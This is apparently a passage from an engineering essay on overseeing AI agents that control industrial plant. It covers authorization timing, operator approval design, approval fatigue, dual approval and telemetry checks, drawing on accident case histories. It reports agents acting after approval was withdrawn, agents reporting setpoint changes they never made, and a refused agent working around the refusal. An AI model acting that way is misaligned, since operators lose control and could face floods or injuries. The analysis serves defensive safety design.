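The Piper Alpha platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. Pump A was out of service for repair under one permit. Under a second permit, a crew had removed the pump's relief valve, which protects against excess pressure, and closed the open pipe with a metal plate. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American process-safety body's summary of the inquiry's report, reports that the crew could not finish the valve job before the end of the shift. Their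 supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff the job's status. At the handover, the outgoing shift mentioned the pump repair but not the valve work, which nobody had recorded in the control room or maintenance logs.

At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They knew about the repair permit for pump A. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) explains that the repair had not yet begun and the fault was not especially serious, so bringing pump A back into service was a reasonable idea. Neither the repair permit nor the permit for the missing valve referred to the other. Staff filed suspended permits in the safety office by trade, not by location, so even a search there might have missed the valve permit. The valve's position was also out of sight, about 8 meters above the pump and 15 meters away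 from it.

The operators probably began to restart pump A, and condensate escaped from the loosely fitted plate. As little as 30 kg of it may have caused the first explosion, at about 22:00. No lock prevented a restart. The operators had to restore the pump's electrical power and open its valves, which they could do with buttons on a panel beside it.

Das requires a permit that names one unit to fail on any other. This is right for a grant, but a prohibition must also apply to devices that depend on the one it names. On Piper Alpha, an open job on the relief valve should have blocked pump A, but nobody could find the valve's valid permit by asking about the pump. An enforcement point that looked only for records with the pump's exact name would have missed it too. The plant therefore needs a list of which devices depend on one another, and the check should treat unfinished work on any of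 them as a reason to refuse.

The inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they had too little training and that nobody monitored it. Permits often lacked signatures and gas test results. Software that checked permits would not necessarily have saved the platform, because it would have depended on the same people to fill them in.

### When the authority changes while a command waits

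Even a complete and correct authorization can go out of date between the check and the action. Suppose the enforcement point approves the tank agent's command at 12:00:00 and queues it behind other traffic. At 12:00:20 the supervisor learns that the crew is still in the trench and withdraws the authorization. At 12:00:40 the command reaches the controller and the inflow rises. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. It can also happen if the authorization stays in force but the plant changes, for example when a technician switches the valve to manual control before the command arrives.

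Santos-Grueiro's answer, commit-time authorization, requires the system to verify that the authority is valid and make the change in one indivisible step. This is difficult when one system holds the approvals and another controls the equipment, because neither can freeze the other's records. In the paper's solution, the approval service confirms that the approval is still valid and issues a reservation for one exact action on one version of the target, with an expiry time and a single-use number. The system that controls the target then uses up the reservation and makes the change in a single step. An expired or used reservation has no effect.

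All the conditions must also come from the same approval. Suppose the supervisor approves 320 m³/h while outlet pump 1 is running. The plant then switches to outlet pump 2, and the supervisor issues a second approval for the new arrangement but soon withdraws it. A system that checks each condition separately might find that the first approval is still in force and that the second matches the pump now running, even though no valid approval covers the current arrangement. Santos-Grueiro requires the system to reject this combination.

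The most direct test used two separate services, one for approvals and one for help-desk tickets. Language models prepared an update to a ticket, and the researcher then altered the approval but not the ticket. The researcher tested five checking methods in four situations, with 15 runs for each combination, or 300 in all. When the approval lapsed before the last check, a method that confirmed only that the ticket was unchanged still let the update through in all 15 runs. Rereading the approval stopped it. But when the approval was withdrawn just after the rereading, that method also let the update through in all 15 runs, and only the reservation method stopped it. Every method allowed properly authorized updates. The models only copied out a prepared request, so the 15 runs are repetitions of a software test and not independent samples of agent behavior.

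In a second experiment, agents running on five models carried out 18 tasks on software services. They were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how often the agents completed the task without authority when nothing enforced the rule.

| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
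|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused the rest. The first column does not measure disobedience, since in 22 of the 36 cases the agent could not have discovered the change. The last column is more troubling because the agents could have looked up the status at any time, but only GPT-5.6 Sol did so regularly. Sonnet 5.5, which obeyed every notice it received, checked after the change in just 12 of 36 runs. Notifying agents promptly is clearly worthwhile, but a withdrawal can always come after the last notice they read.

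In a third experiment, agents repaired faulty software and then published the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 made 12 attempts to publish after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. All 12 succeeded when the release service checked only the code, which passed its tests each time. The service refused all 12 when it also checked the approval at the moment of release. In 11 of those runs, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a separate test environment it had approval to use. In the other, it stopped. An agent can therefore continue useful work after a refusal if the owner has authorized an alternative in advance.

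None of these tests involved industrial equipment. The absence of unauthorized changes under protection is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the protected service and the scoring program in the agent experiment applied the same rule. A computer-checked proof supports the design, but it assumes that no command can bypass the protected component. A real plant would have to establish that for itself. In an example from Das, the assumption fails because an agent can avoid every check by sending raw Modbus messages to the same controller.

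Once the approval service issues a reservation, the reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the supervisor withdraws the approval. The expiry time therefore limits how long a withdrawn approval can still have an effect, apart from small differences between the two systems' clocks. The acceptable delay depends on the process. If a command to raise the tank's inflow goes through a few seconds after the withdrawal, the supervisor still has nearly 15 minutes to lower the setpoint again. But if a command closes a breaker on a line that a crew has just begun to repair, there is no time to correct it, so the crew needs a physical lock.

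Very short expiry times cause problems too. In one of Santos-Grueiro's load tests, 16 requests at a time ran through a single program, and almost none finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When each request had its own program, about 96% did. The complete procedure typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is too slow for a control loop that repeats every few milliseconds but fast enough for an agent that changes a setpoint a few times an hour.

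An authorization's conditions must also be limited to facts relevant to the action. When 16 requests targeted the same record, only one succeeded, because the first change created a new version and the other 15 reservations referred to the old one. A plant's readings change constantly, so an authorization tied to the exact state of the whole plant would almost never be usable. In a smaller comparison, Santos-Grueiro's system accepted nine harmless actions when it checked only the facts relevant to each one, but refused all nine when any change in the service was grounds for refusal. For the tank, the relevant conditions might be that the controller is in remote mode, the outlet is open and nobody is working in the trench. A new reading from a pump at the other end of the site should not invalidate the authorization.

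## When does an operator's approval count as evidence?

Even if an authorization sets every limit correctly, it may not settle whether the tank agent should raise the inflow right now. A person decides that by approving or refusing the specific increase from 200 to 320 m³/h. The plant's software records the decision as a click, which proves only that someone pressed a button. The click's value as evidence depends on who pressed the button, what they could see, and what would have happened if they had refused.

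The five conditions below are an engineering argument, though guidance and standards support parts of them.

- The approver is qualified to run this unit and is on duty. An authorization may name a role, but an approval needs a named person. It should lapse at the shift change, because the next operator may know a reason to refuse.
- The approver sees the exact command and the current state of the plant.
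- The approver has time to refuse. If the software sends the command after 30 seconds of silence, nobody has decided anything.
- The approver is independent of whoever proposed the action. A supervisor who asked the agent for more water and then approves its proposal has only repeated the request.
- A refusal stops the action, along with other routes to the same effect.

In its voluntary guidance, CISA advises owners to limit how much AI actively controls OT without a human in the loop. It also urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

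Small plants will struggle to get independent approval. A waterworks with one operator on the night shift has no second qualified person on site. If that operator asked for the change, their approval shows that a responsible person wanted it, but it isn't an independent check. The owner can postpone such changes until morning or let an on-call engineer approve them remotely, provided the engineer sees the same readings as the operator.

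The plant must also be able to show that a person gave the approval, because an agent working through an engineer's open session could press the button itself. Standard 62443-4-2 (ISA, 2018), which covers control system components, requires any component with a user interface to be able to establish whether a particular person took an action, such as approving a work order. This requirement extends to software processes only at the highest of four security levels. Below that level, a log may record the agent's click under the engineer's name.

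### An approval screen for the tank

Suppose the agent's request arrives at 12:01, within the authorization's window of 12:00 to 12:10. The screen could show the supervisor the following.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Tank agent 1, received at 12:01:00 |
| Command | Inflow controller of tank 1, inflow setpoint from 200 to 320 m³/h |
| Plant now | Level 3.0 m at 12:00:58, outflow 200 m³/h, controller in remote mode |
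| If demand stays flat | Level reaches the 4.5 m limit in 15 minutes |
| Way back | Return the setpoint to 200 m³/h, which stops the rise |
| Open reports | Level sensor stuck last week; crew in the downstream trench has not reported out |
| Agent's reason | Forecast rise in demand |
| Answers | Approve or refuse |
| No answer by 12:06 | The command does not run |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, recommends that an approval request include a plain-language summary, a signal of how easily someone can undo the action, and a clear statement that the agent pauses if nobody answers. It also suggests a button for modifying the request. In a plant, a modified value is a new command, so it would have to pass every check again. The agent's reason for the action belongs below the instrument readings, because a persuasive explanation can make an operator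 less inclined to look at them.

The line about flat demand matters because a command alone may reveal little about its effect. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) states that approval protects only the effects the approver is asked about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. The tank's equivalent would be a request to "run the Saturday sequence" that doesn't list the eight valve movements involved.

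The enforcement point should generate the command shown on the supervisor's screen from the message it will send, and the readings should come from the instruments. If the agent wrote the screen's text, the supervisor might approve 230 m³/h while the command contained 320. This is plausible because the agents on Joo and Kim's air-handling plant reported setpoint changes they had never made.

### Rejected work must stop, and approved work must finish

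A well-designed approval screen is useless if the software behind it ignores the operator's answer. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' actions follow the decisions people record. Under their definition of refusal safety, no effect the person currently denies occurs after the decision, even if the agent later reverses that effect. Bounded authorization completeness means that every action the person still authorizes finishes within a set horizon, as long as it remains possible and its conditions still hold. The work remaining at any moment is what the latest decision authorizes, minus what independent evidence shows to be complete.

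A system needs both properties, because an agent can achieve perfect refusal safety by never acting, or complete every approved task by always acting. Completing approved tasks also affects safety. Suppose the supervisor approves starting a second outlet pump together with raising the inflow to match. If the software raises the inflow but loses the instruction to start the pump, the tank fills toward its limit, even though the supervisor approved nothing dangerous.

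The first experiment simulated retail customer service, in which agents cancel orders and change addresses. Three models each faced 100 cases, once with an approval and once with a refusal. No model carried out a refused action in any of the 300 refusal cases, and the models completed 293 of the 300 approved tasks. GPT-6.1-Sol left four unfinished, Claude Haiku 5.5 three and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash none. In one of the failures, GPT-6.1-Sol carried out one approved cancellation and then asked again about another that the customer had already approved. Some of the other repeat questions were reasonable, such as when the agent had found a price difference.

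Deng and colleagues then ran 3,300 more episodes, all with approvals, to compare five ways of presenting the decision to the model. The table gives the number of completed episodes.

| Prompt | GPT-6.1-Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 474 of 500 | 494 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Approved action restated | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 144 of 150 |
| Affirmative wording only | 138 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
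| Action card from the system | 144 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| Original plus a ledger of approved and completed work | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |

Only the ledger produced no omissions with any model. The top row covers all 100 tasks and the others cover a random 30, so the rows are not directly comparable. None of the differences on matched tasks was statistically significant. A ledger is still easy to keep and useful to a plant for other reasons.

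The software that runs the agent caused larger losses than the models did. The researchers tested four agent-building toolkits, each with a different approval design. In Google's ADK, when one reply approved two cancellations, only one ran. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, and never when the approvals arrived separately. CrewAI dropped 336 of 672 approved actions because, after certain pauses, it recorded the approval but never returned to the approved step. It ran none of the 672 refused actions, and fixing its scheduling recovered all the missing ones that had been approved.

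Agno, another of the toolkits, made the more dangerous error of executing transfers that were no longer approved. A person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve remained in the account, and another payment then used up the reserve. The transfer still went through in all four approved runs with each model. In another test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, but the software executed the old transfer before processing the new instruction. An operator who changes "raise tank 1" to "raise tank 2" could run into the same fault.

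In the last experiment, the researchers examined 100 public workflows on n8n, a platform for connecting programs into automatic sequences. They could fairly compare approval and refusal in 59 workflows, and 4 of those carried out the protected action after a refusal. Three never checked the answer. One of these sent a customer reply, another queued a video for production, and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved". All four had a visible approval step, so an inspector who checked only for that step would have passed them.

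None of these systems was industrial, and Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose faults, so the failure rates they found do not predict a plant's. A plant owner can still use their method. Before connecting an agent to a controller, the owner can send the same harmless command twice to a test controller, approve it once and refuse it once, and read the result from the controller rather than from the agent's report.

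A refused agent may also look for another way to reach its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests. The agent continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. If the supervisor refuses a request to increase inflow to the tank, an agent trying to raise the level could ask to throttle the outlet instead. The refusal should therefore apply to the effect, here a rising level, for as long as the supervisor's reason lasts.

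### How often do people catch a bad request?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and overlook evidence against it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. CISA describes automation bias when it warns that operators who rely on AI may miss critical safety information that the AI has also missed. The available figures come from users of software agents, mostly programmers, whose tools already ask for permission many times a day.

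Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure is not strong evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 10 in 1,000 were wrong. The same users' 39% rejection rate for the agent's plans is more informative. It suggests that people read more closely when a request is larger and rarer, though many of those rejections probably concern taste rather than danger.

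A controlled test measured vigilance more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%). They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but not why testers missed about five in six even early in a session. They may have trusted the agent, misread the command or cared little about a project that was not theirs.

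An operator who would have to deal with a flooded building has more reason to read the screen than the participants in Anthropic's test did, so the test's 13.6% figure is not an estimate for a control room. Anthropic also published the test to support replacing most approval prompts in its product with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

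A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports, and attributes it to users avoiding hundreds of prompts per session. Control rooms could develop the same habit, for example if a busy shift asked the vendor for an "approve all" button.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A thousand consecutive approvals are therefore weak evidence for giving the tank agent wider limits unless the owner knows how many bad proposals the reviewers would have caught. The owner can find out by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal that the enforcement point will never execute. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when, and the screen must reveal each test immediately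 after the operator responds so that nobody acts on a false picture of the plant.

Repeating a wrong proposal makes it more likely to be approved, even by a good reviewer. Someone who catches it 70% of the time has only a 34% chance of catching it all three times, if each attempt is independent. A plant can limit how often an agent may repeat a refused request, but as *Approve What, Exactly?* points out about attackers, each remaining attempt is another chance for the reviewer to make a mistake.

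### What a second approver adds

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones, so three get through. A second reviewer who judges independently and has the same catch rate reduces that to 0.9 on average. If the second reviewer instead assumes the first has already checked the details, and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, 2.1 get through on average. These rates are assumed, but they show how much the benefit of a second reviewer depends on independence.

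Two reviewers can also miss the same things without influencing each other. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check failed to block 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Two supervisors who read the same stuck level sensor on the tank would both approve, so the second should look at a different instrument or call someone who can see the water.

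Industrial security standards call this arrangement dual approval. IEC 62443-3-3, which covers whole control systems, lists it as an enhancement to its authorization requirement (SR 2.1 RE 4 in the Secure Controls Framework's mapping of the standard). The matching requirement for components, in ISA's 62443-4-2, is that they "shall support dual approval when action can result in serious impact" on the industrial process. A note to the requirement gives the example of changing a critical process's setpoint. The tank agent's request fits that description on a plant where an overflow would be serious.

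The dual approval requirement applies only at security level 4, which is meant to withstand well-resourced, highly motivated attackers who know industrial systems. It also concerns what the equipment can do, so an owner could buy a controller that supports dual approval and never turn that feature on. The requirement does not specify how independent the two approvers must be or that both must be people, and the standard counts software processes as users. An owner should not count the agent's proposal as one of the two approvals, because that would leave only one human check.

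The note also advises against requiring dual approval for actions needed immediately to protect health, safety or the environment, such as an emergency shutdown. If the tank is about to overflow, closing the inlet must not wait for a second approval.

Outside emergencies, the main drawback of a second review is the time it takes. At two minutes per review, checking nearly all of the 1,000 proposals again takes about 33 hours and, at best, stops 2.1 more errors. The standard's advice to reserve dual approval for actions that require very high confidence therefore makes sense. A second reviewer who sees few requests is also less likely to tire.

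### Approving an operating envelope in advance

Even a single approver may be too slow or too passive to be a real check. If an agent submits a proposal every two minutes and the operator needs two minutes to review each one, the operator would have no time for anything else and would soon stop reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives five hundred, and its models show that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. These results come from modeling, not from a study of people.

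If a reviewer sees all of the same 1,000 proposals and catches only 30% of the 10 wrong ones, 7 get through. If fixed rules instead clear 800 routine proposals, 1 of them wrong, the reviewer sees only the other 200. If the reviewer, now fresher, catches 70% of the 9 wrong proposals in that group, 2.7 get through on average, which makes 3.7 in total. The result depends heavily on the rules. If they wrongly clear 6 of the 10, the total rises to 7.2, slightly worse than having the reviewer check everything.

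A practical answer to the objection is to let people approve an operating envelope in advance and ask them only about actions outside it. On the tank, engineers might allow inflow setpoints from 200 to 240 m³/h while the level is below 3.5 m and the controller is in remote mode. At the highest setpoint and the lowest outflow, the tank gains 40 m³/h. It can hold another 20 m³ between 3.5 m and the high limit, so operators would have at least 30 minutes to respond to a mistake. The step to 320 m³/h is outside the envelope and still needs approval. Software agents already use a similar arrangement. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes rules that always block dangerous actions, rules that allow low-risk ones, and a person who decides the rest, based on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

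This does not meet the second condition for a valid approval, because the people who approve the envelope see neither the exact command nor the state of the plant when it runs. They also have to foresee every relevant circumstance. A mistake in the envelope affects every command until someone notices it, whereas misjudging a single proposal causes only one bad action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies the same weakness in sandboxes, which are closed-off areas where coding agents may act without asking. Sandboxes reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic, but they protect users only if someone has configured the boundary correctly.

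People may not be more vigilant when an agent asks for approval only at the edge of preset limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared permission rules that users wrote in advance with two other designs, one of which asked them case by case. The advance rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval. Users with such rules saw fewer prompts about overreaching actions but approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the advance rules, the rules allowed 15 automatically and users approved the other 133 when asked. Process engineers who derive an operating envelope from a tank's dimensions may well write better rules than these users did, but that would not help if an operator approves a request at the edge of the envelope without checking it.

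Operators also lose manual skills faster under an envelope, because the agent handles the ordinary cases alone. An owner can preserve some practice by having operators run the tank by hand on certain shifts.

The largest loss may be that the supervisor no longer gets the chance to refuse because of something no instrument records, such as the crew in the trench. The envelope lets the agent raise the inflow from 200 to 240 m³/h without asking, so whoever sends a crew there must remember to suspend the envelope first.

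## What must telemetry show, and how old may it be?

The supervisor who approves the step to 320 m³/h and the engineers who draw up an operating envelope both assume that the tank's level reading will be correct when the command runs. If the reading is wrong or out of date, a harmful command can still get through despite valid authorization and careful approval. The enforcement point must therefore read the instruments itself, just before the equipment changes, rather than rely on figures the agent attaches to its request.

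The agent's data will often be older than the enforcement point's. In its voluntary guidance, CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network, so that an AI system has no permanent connection into it. It also warns that cloud connections can add delay. An agent can plan with data a few minutes old, but the last check before a write needs readings from inside the control network.

### What to check before a write

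The table lists the information about the tank that the enforcement point should have. The list is based on engineering judgment, and no known law or standard prescribes it for AI agents.

| Item | On the tank | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Process value | Level 3.0 m, inflow and outflow 200 m³/h | The water is already close to the limit |
| Real position of the device | Inlet valve half open, from a sensor on the valve | The valve has jammed and will not close again |
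| Mode | Remote | A technician is moving the valve by hand |
| Interlocks and bypasses | Overfill shut-off in service | Someone disabled the shut-off for a test and forgot it |
| Active alarms | None on the level or the outlet pump | The outlet pump has stopped and no water is leaving |
| People at work | Crew in the trench downstream | The higher flow floods the trench |

A bypass is a temporary override of an interlock or protection, usually for maintenance or testing. NRC's *Task I.D*, part of the US nuclear regulator's work on control rooms, suggests that a display of bypassed and inoperable safety systems could help prevent errors such as valves left in the wrong position after maintenance. An agent needs the same information in a form that software can read.

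An empty alarm list is reassuring only if the alarm system is running. In an Ohio control room before the 2003 North American blackout, it was not. The enforcement point should therefore also check for a regular signal that the alarm software is running.

Telemetry alone cannot fill in the last row, so the enforcement point must combine it with permits, locks and the crews' reports that they have left.

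### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, pumps at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped feeding water to the steam generators, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but stuck open when it should have closed 13 seconds into the accident. A light in the control room indicated that the electric power used to open the valve was off, so the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

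The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 120 m³ of cooling water, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line. The operators also cut back the emergency water supply because another instrument showed a high water level in the tank the valve was attached to. Much of the reactor core was no longer under water and suffered severe damage.

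The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. It was meant to help with this fault, but it showed only the signal sent to the valve. The NRC counted about 150 times that such relief valves had operated at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, and found three cases of a valve sticking open. An operator who assumed the valve's position matched the signal would have been right about 98% of the time, so experience gave operators little reason to distrust the light.

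After the accident, US regulators called for control rooms at all licensed reactors to show the position of relief and safety valves, according to NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. Acoustic sensors can detect whether a valve is open without using any information about the command sent to it. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests on six types of valve in which the noise signal was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut.

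The operating limits for one US reactor, available from the NRC, show how a plant can handle missing telemetry. If the pressure switches that indicate relief valve position fail, the reactor may keep running as long as operators can determine the position from other readings, such as the discharge temperature. For another measurement, the reactor may run for 30 days with only one working indication. If none is working, operators have six hours to restore the measurement before they must begin an orderly shutdown.

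The tank's control system probably stores both the inlet valve position requested by the PLC and the position measured by a sensor on the valve. Their names in the database may differ by a single letter. Whoever sets up the enforcement point has to choose the measured position, and should test the choice by disconnecting the valve's drive and sending a command. If the stored position changes while the valve stays still, they have chosen the wrong signal.

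### Texas City: a current reading that was wrong

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, traces the explosion to the start-up of a 52-metre-tall distillation tower. Operators pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours while almost none left, but the display showed the level falling the whole time.

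| Time | Level on the display | Actual height of the liquid |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 48 m |

The percentages referred to a span of only 1.5 m near the bottom of the tower, so the instrument could not show a level above that span. It measured the buoyancy of a solid body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covered the body, the reading depended only on the liquid's density and no longer on its level. Heating made the liquid less dense, which reduced the buoyancy and lowered the reading. The instrument's calibration did not match the density of the hot liquid, and its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different fluid.

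A strict limit on the age of readings would not have helped, because every figure on the display was current. The enforcement point also needs data on each instrument's range and the conditions for which it is valid. If the tank's sensor covered only 0 to 4 m, a reading of 4.0 m would mean "at least 4 m", and the software should not use it in a calculation. The software should also exclude readings taken outside the calibrated temperature or density.

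### Time stamps and quality flags

Many industrial devices send more than a number. OPC UA, the OPC Foundation's widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, adds a status code and can add two time stamps. Its section *7.11 DataValue* distinguishes three conditions. Good means the value is of good quality, Uncertain means its quality is in doubt, and Bad means it is not usable. Software that receives the value must check the code. When the code indicates an error, *7.11.1 General* requires the sending server to remove the value and the receiver to ignore it. For a high-impact action, it makes sense to treat Uncertain values as missing too.

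The time stamps are easier to misread. According to OPC Foundation's *7.11.3 SourceTimestamp*, the source time stamp indicates when the value or its status last changed, and servers must pass it on unaltered. OPC Foundation's *7.11.4 ServerTimestamp* defines the server time stamp as the time when a server received the value or knew it to be accurate. In a chain of servers, each applies its own server time stamp.

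Suppose the tank's level has stood at 3.0 m since 11:20 and the agent's request arrives at 12:01. The source time stamp may still be 11:20 even though the sensor measured the level a second ago, so a rule that rejected old source time stamps would block a sound reading. But a gateway at the far end of the chain could put a current server time stamp on a value delayed for minutes in transit. The enforcement point should use the server closest to the instrument, and the plant's engineers should verify that this server polls the sensor.

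A stuck sensor would produce the same data as the steady tank, with an old source time stamp, a current server time stamp and probably a status of Good. Distinguishing the two requires another measurement.

According to the OPC Foundation, when the status is Bad or Uncertain, the source time stamp reflects when the source noticed the problem or when the server last tried to recover. A failed measurement may therefore have a recent time stamp, so the software has to check the status before it calculates the measurement's age.

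Measuring a reading's age correctly requires clocks that agree. If the sensor's clock runs three minutes fast, a reading that is five minutes old appears to be two minutes old. The plant should synchronize its clocks to a common source and add the largest remaining difference between them to the age of every reading. A time stamp in the future indicates a clock fault, and the enforcement point should reject the reading.

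### Deriving the age limit

How old a reading may be depends on how fast the process can change and how far it is from its limits. Suppose the tank's level sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m. If it read 3.0 m, the water was at most 3.1 m deep at that time. At the lowest outflow, the step to 320 m³/h adds 120 m³/h to the tank, which has a floor area of 20 m², so the level rises by 0.1 m a minute. The water therefore needs at least (4.5 − 3.0 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 14 minutes from the time of the reading to reach the high limit of 4.5 m.

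Part of this time has already gone when the command runs, because the reading has an age. More passes before the next trusted reading, which is the first chance to notice a mistake. Stopping the action takes time as well, here one minute to return the setpoint to 200 m³/h and let the valve move. The three must fit into the 14 minutes together:

age of the reading + time to the next trusted reading + time to stop ≤ (limit − reading − sensor error) ÷ worst-case rate of change

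After the minute for stopping, 13 minutes remain for the age and the wait. The table applies the formula to four cases.

| Evidence | Age | Next reading | Time to stop | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian export, 15 minutes old | 15 min | Due now | 1 min | 16 min | Fails |
| Historian export, just arrived | 0 | 15 min | 1 min | 16 min | Fails |
| Live reading | 10 s | 10 s | 1 min | 1 min 20 s | Passes |
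| Live reading, then a lost connection | 10 s | 13 min | 1 min | 14 min 10 s | Fails |

The data in the second row can't justify this step, even though it is new. With an export every 15 minutes, the data's age and the wait for the next export always add up to 15 minutes, so no export on that schedule is enough. In the last row, the write was acceptable when it happened, and the problem arose afterwards. The PLC therefore needs an automatic rule that lowers the setpoint if no trusted reading arrives within 12 minutes and 50 seconds of the command. If that rule depended on the agent, a crashed agent would leave the tank filling.

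The time left shrinks as the tank fills. At a reading of 4.0 m, 4 minutes are left, or 3 after allowing one minute for stopping. At 4.3 m no time remains, and even a perfectly current reading cannot justify the step. The sensor error also shortens the response time under the operating envelope of 200 to 240 m³/h. Starting from 3.5 m, operators have 27 minutes instead of 30 before the water may reach the limit.

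### Where the formula stops working

The worst-case rate must cover every fault the plant considers credible. If the outlet pump can stop, the tank gains the full 320 m³/h, the level rises by about 0.27 m a minute, and the 14 minutes fall to 5 minutes and 15 seconds. Returning the setpoint to 200 m³/h would no longer stop the rise, so the stopping action would have to close the inlet.

The formula assumes that the level rose at the full rate while the reading aged. This is stricter than necessary if the inflow was still 200 m³/h, because the water could not have risen at all, but it allows for the possibility that a second agent or a delayed command had already raised the inflow. If the plant's records prove that the inflow did not change, engineers could reasonably use a lower rate for that part of the calculation.

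Some processes accelerate. For example, a chemical reaction that releases heat can speed up as it gets hotter, so the rate at the time of the command underestimates the rate a few minutes later. Other processes continue after the stop command has been carried out. At Texas City, CSB found that outflow matched inflow by 13:02 and exceeded it by 13:04, but heat continued to expand the liquid until it spilled over the top. The relief valves opened at about 13:14, so a "time to stop" based on the valve alone would have been far too short. For such processes, the plant needs a tested simulation or a limit set low enough to allow for the overshoot.

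The formula is no use for actions with an immediate effect, such as closing a breaker, because they leave no time for a second reading. Most actions affect more than one quantity, so the plant has to calculate the time for each limit and use the shortest. For example, drawing 320 m³/h for the tank might empty the reservoir that supplies it.

### Why one sensor may not be enough

The error of 0.1 m applies to a sensor that is working properly. A sensor that drifts by 1 cm a month could exceed that error within a year, and a stuck one can be wrong by any amount. The usual remedy is a second sensor. Suppose each of the two gives an undetected wrong reading once in 1,000 checks. If their faults are independent, both are wrong about once in a million checks. If a tenth of the faults have a shared cause, both are wrong about once in 10,000 checks, a hundred times as often.

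At Texas City, the operators had three ways to notice the high level, and all of them failed: the transmitter, a separate alarm, and a glass tube that showed the liquid. According to the CSB, leaking isolation valves had kept workers from repairing the transmitter and the alarm, and probably from cleaning the glass, which had been unreadable for years. The silent alarm then strengthened the operator's belief that the transmitter was right. Instruments that depend on the same neglected maintenance are not independent checks on one another.

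Testing can miss such faults. Another alarm, on the drum that received the overflow, had a hole in its float. Technicians tested this alarm every six months, often by pushing the float up with a metal rod. This showed that the switch worked but not that the float would rise with the liquid. CSB cites the manufacturer's method, which raises the liquid level instead.

If two sensors disagree by more than their combined error, at least one is faulty, but the readings don't show which. For example, if the tank's two sensors read 3.0 m and 4.2 m and their combined error is 0.2 m, the agent's command should wait while someone investigates. Operators who must act in the meantime should assume the higher reading is correct, because the danger is an overflow. With a third sensor, the plant can use the middle value and keep running after a single fault.

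### Checking readings against physics

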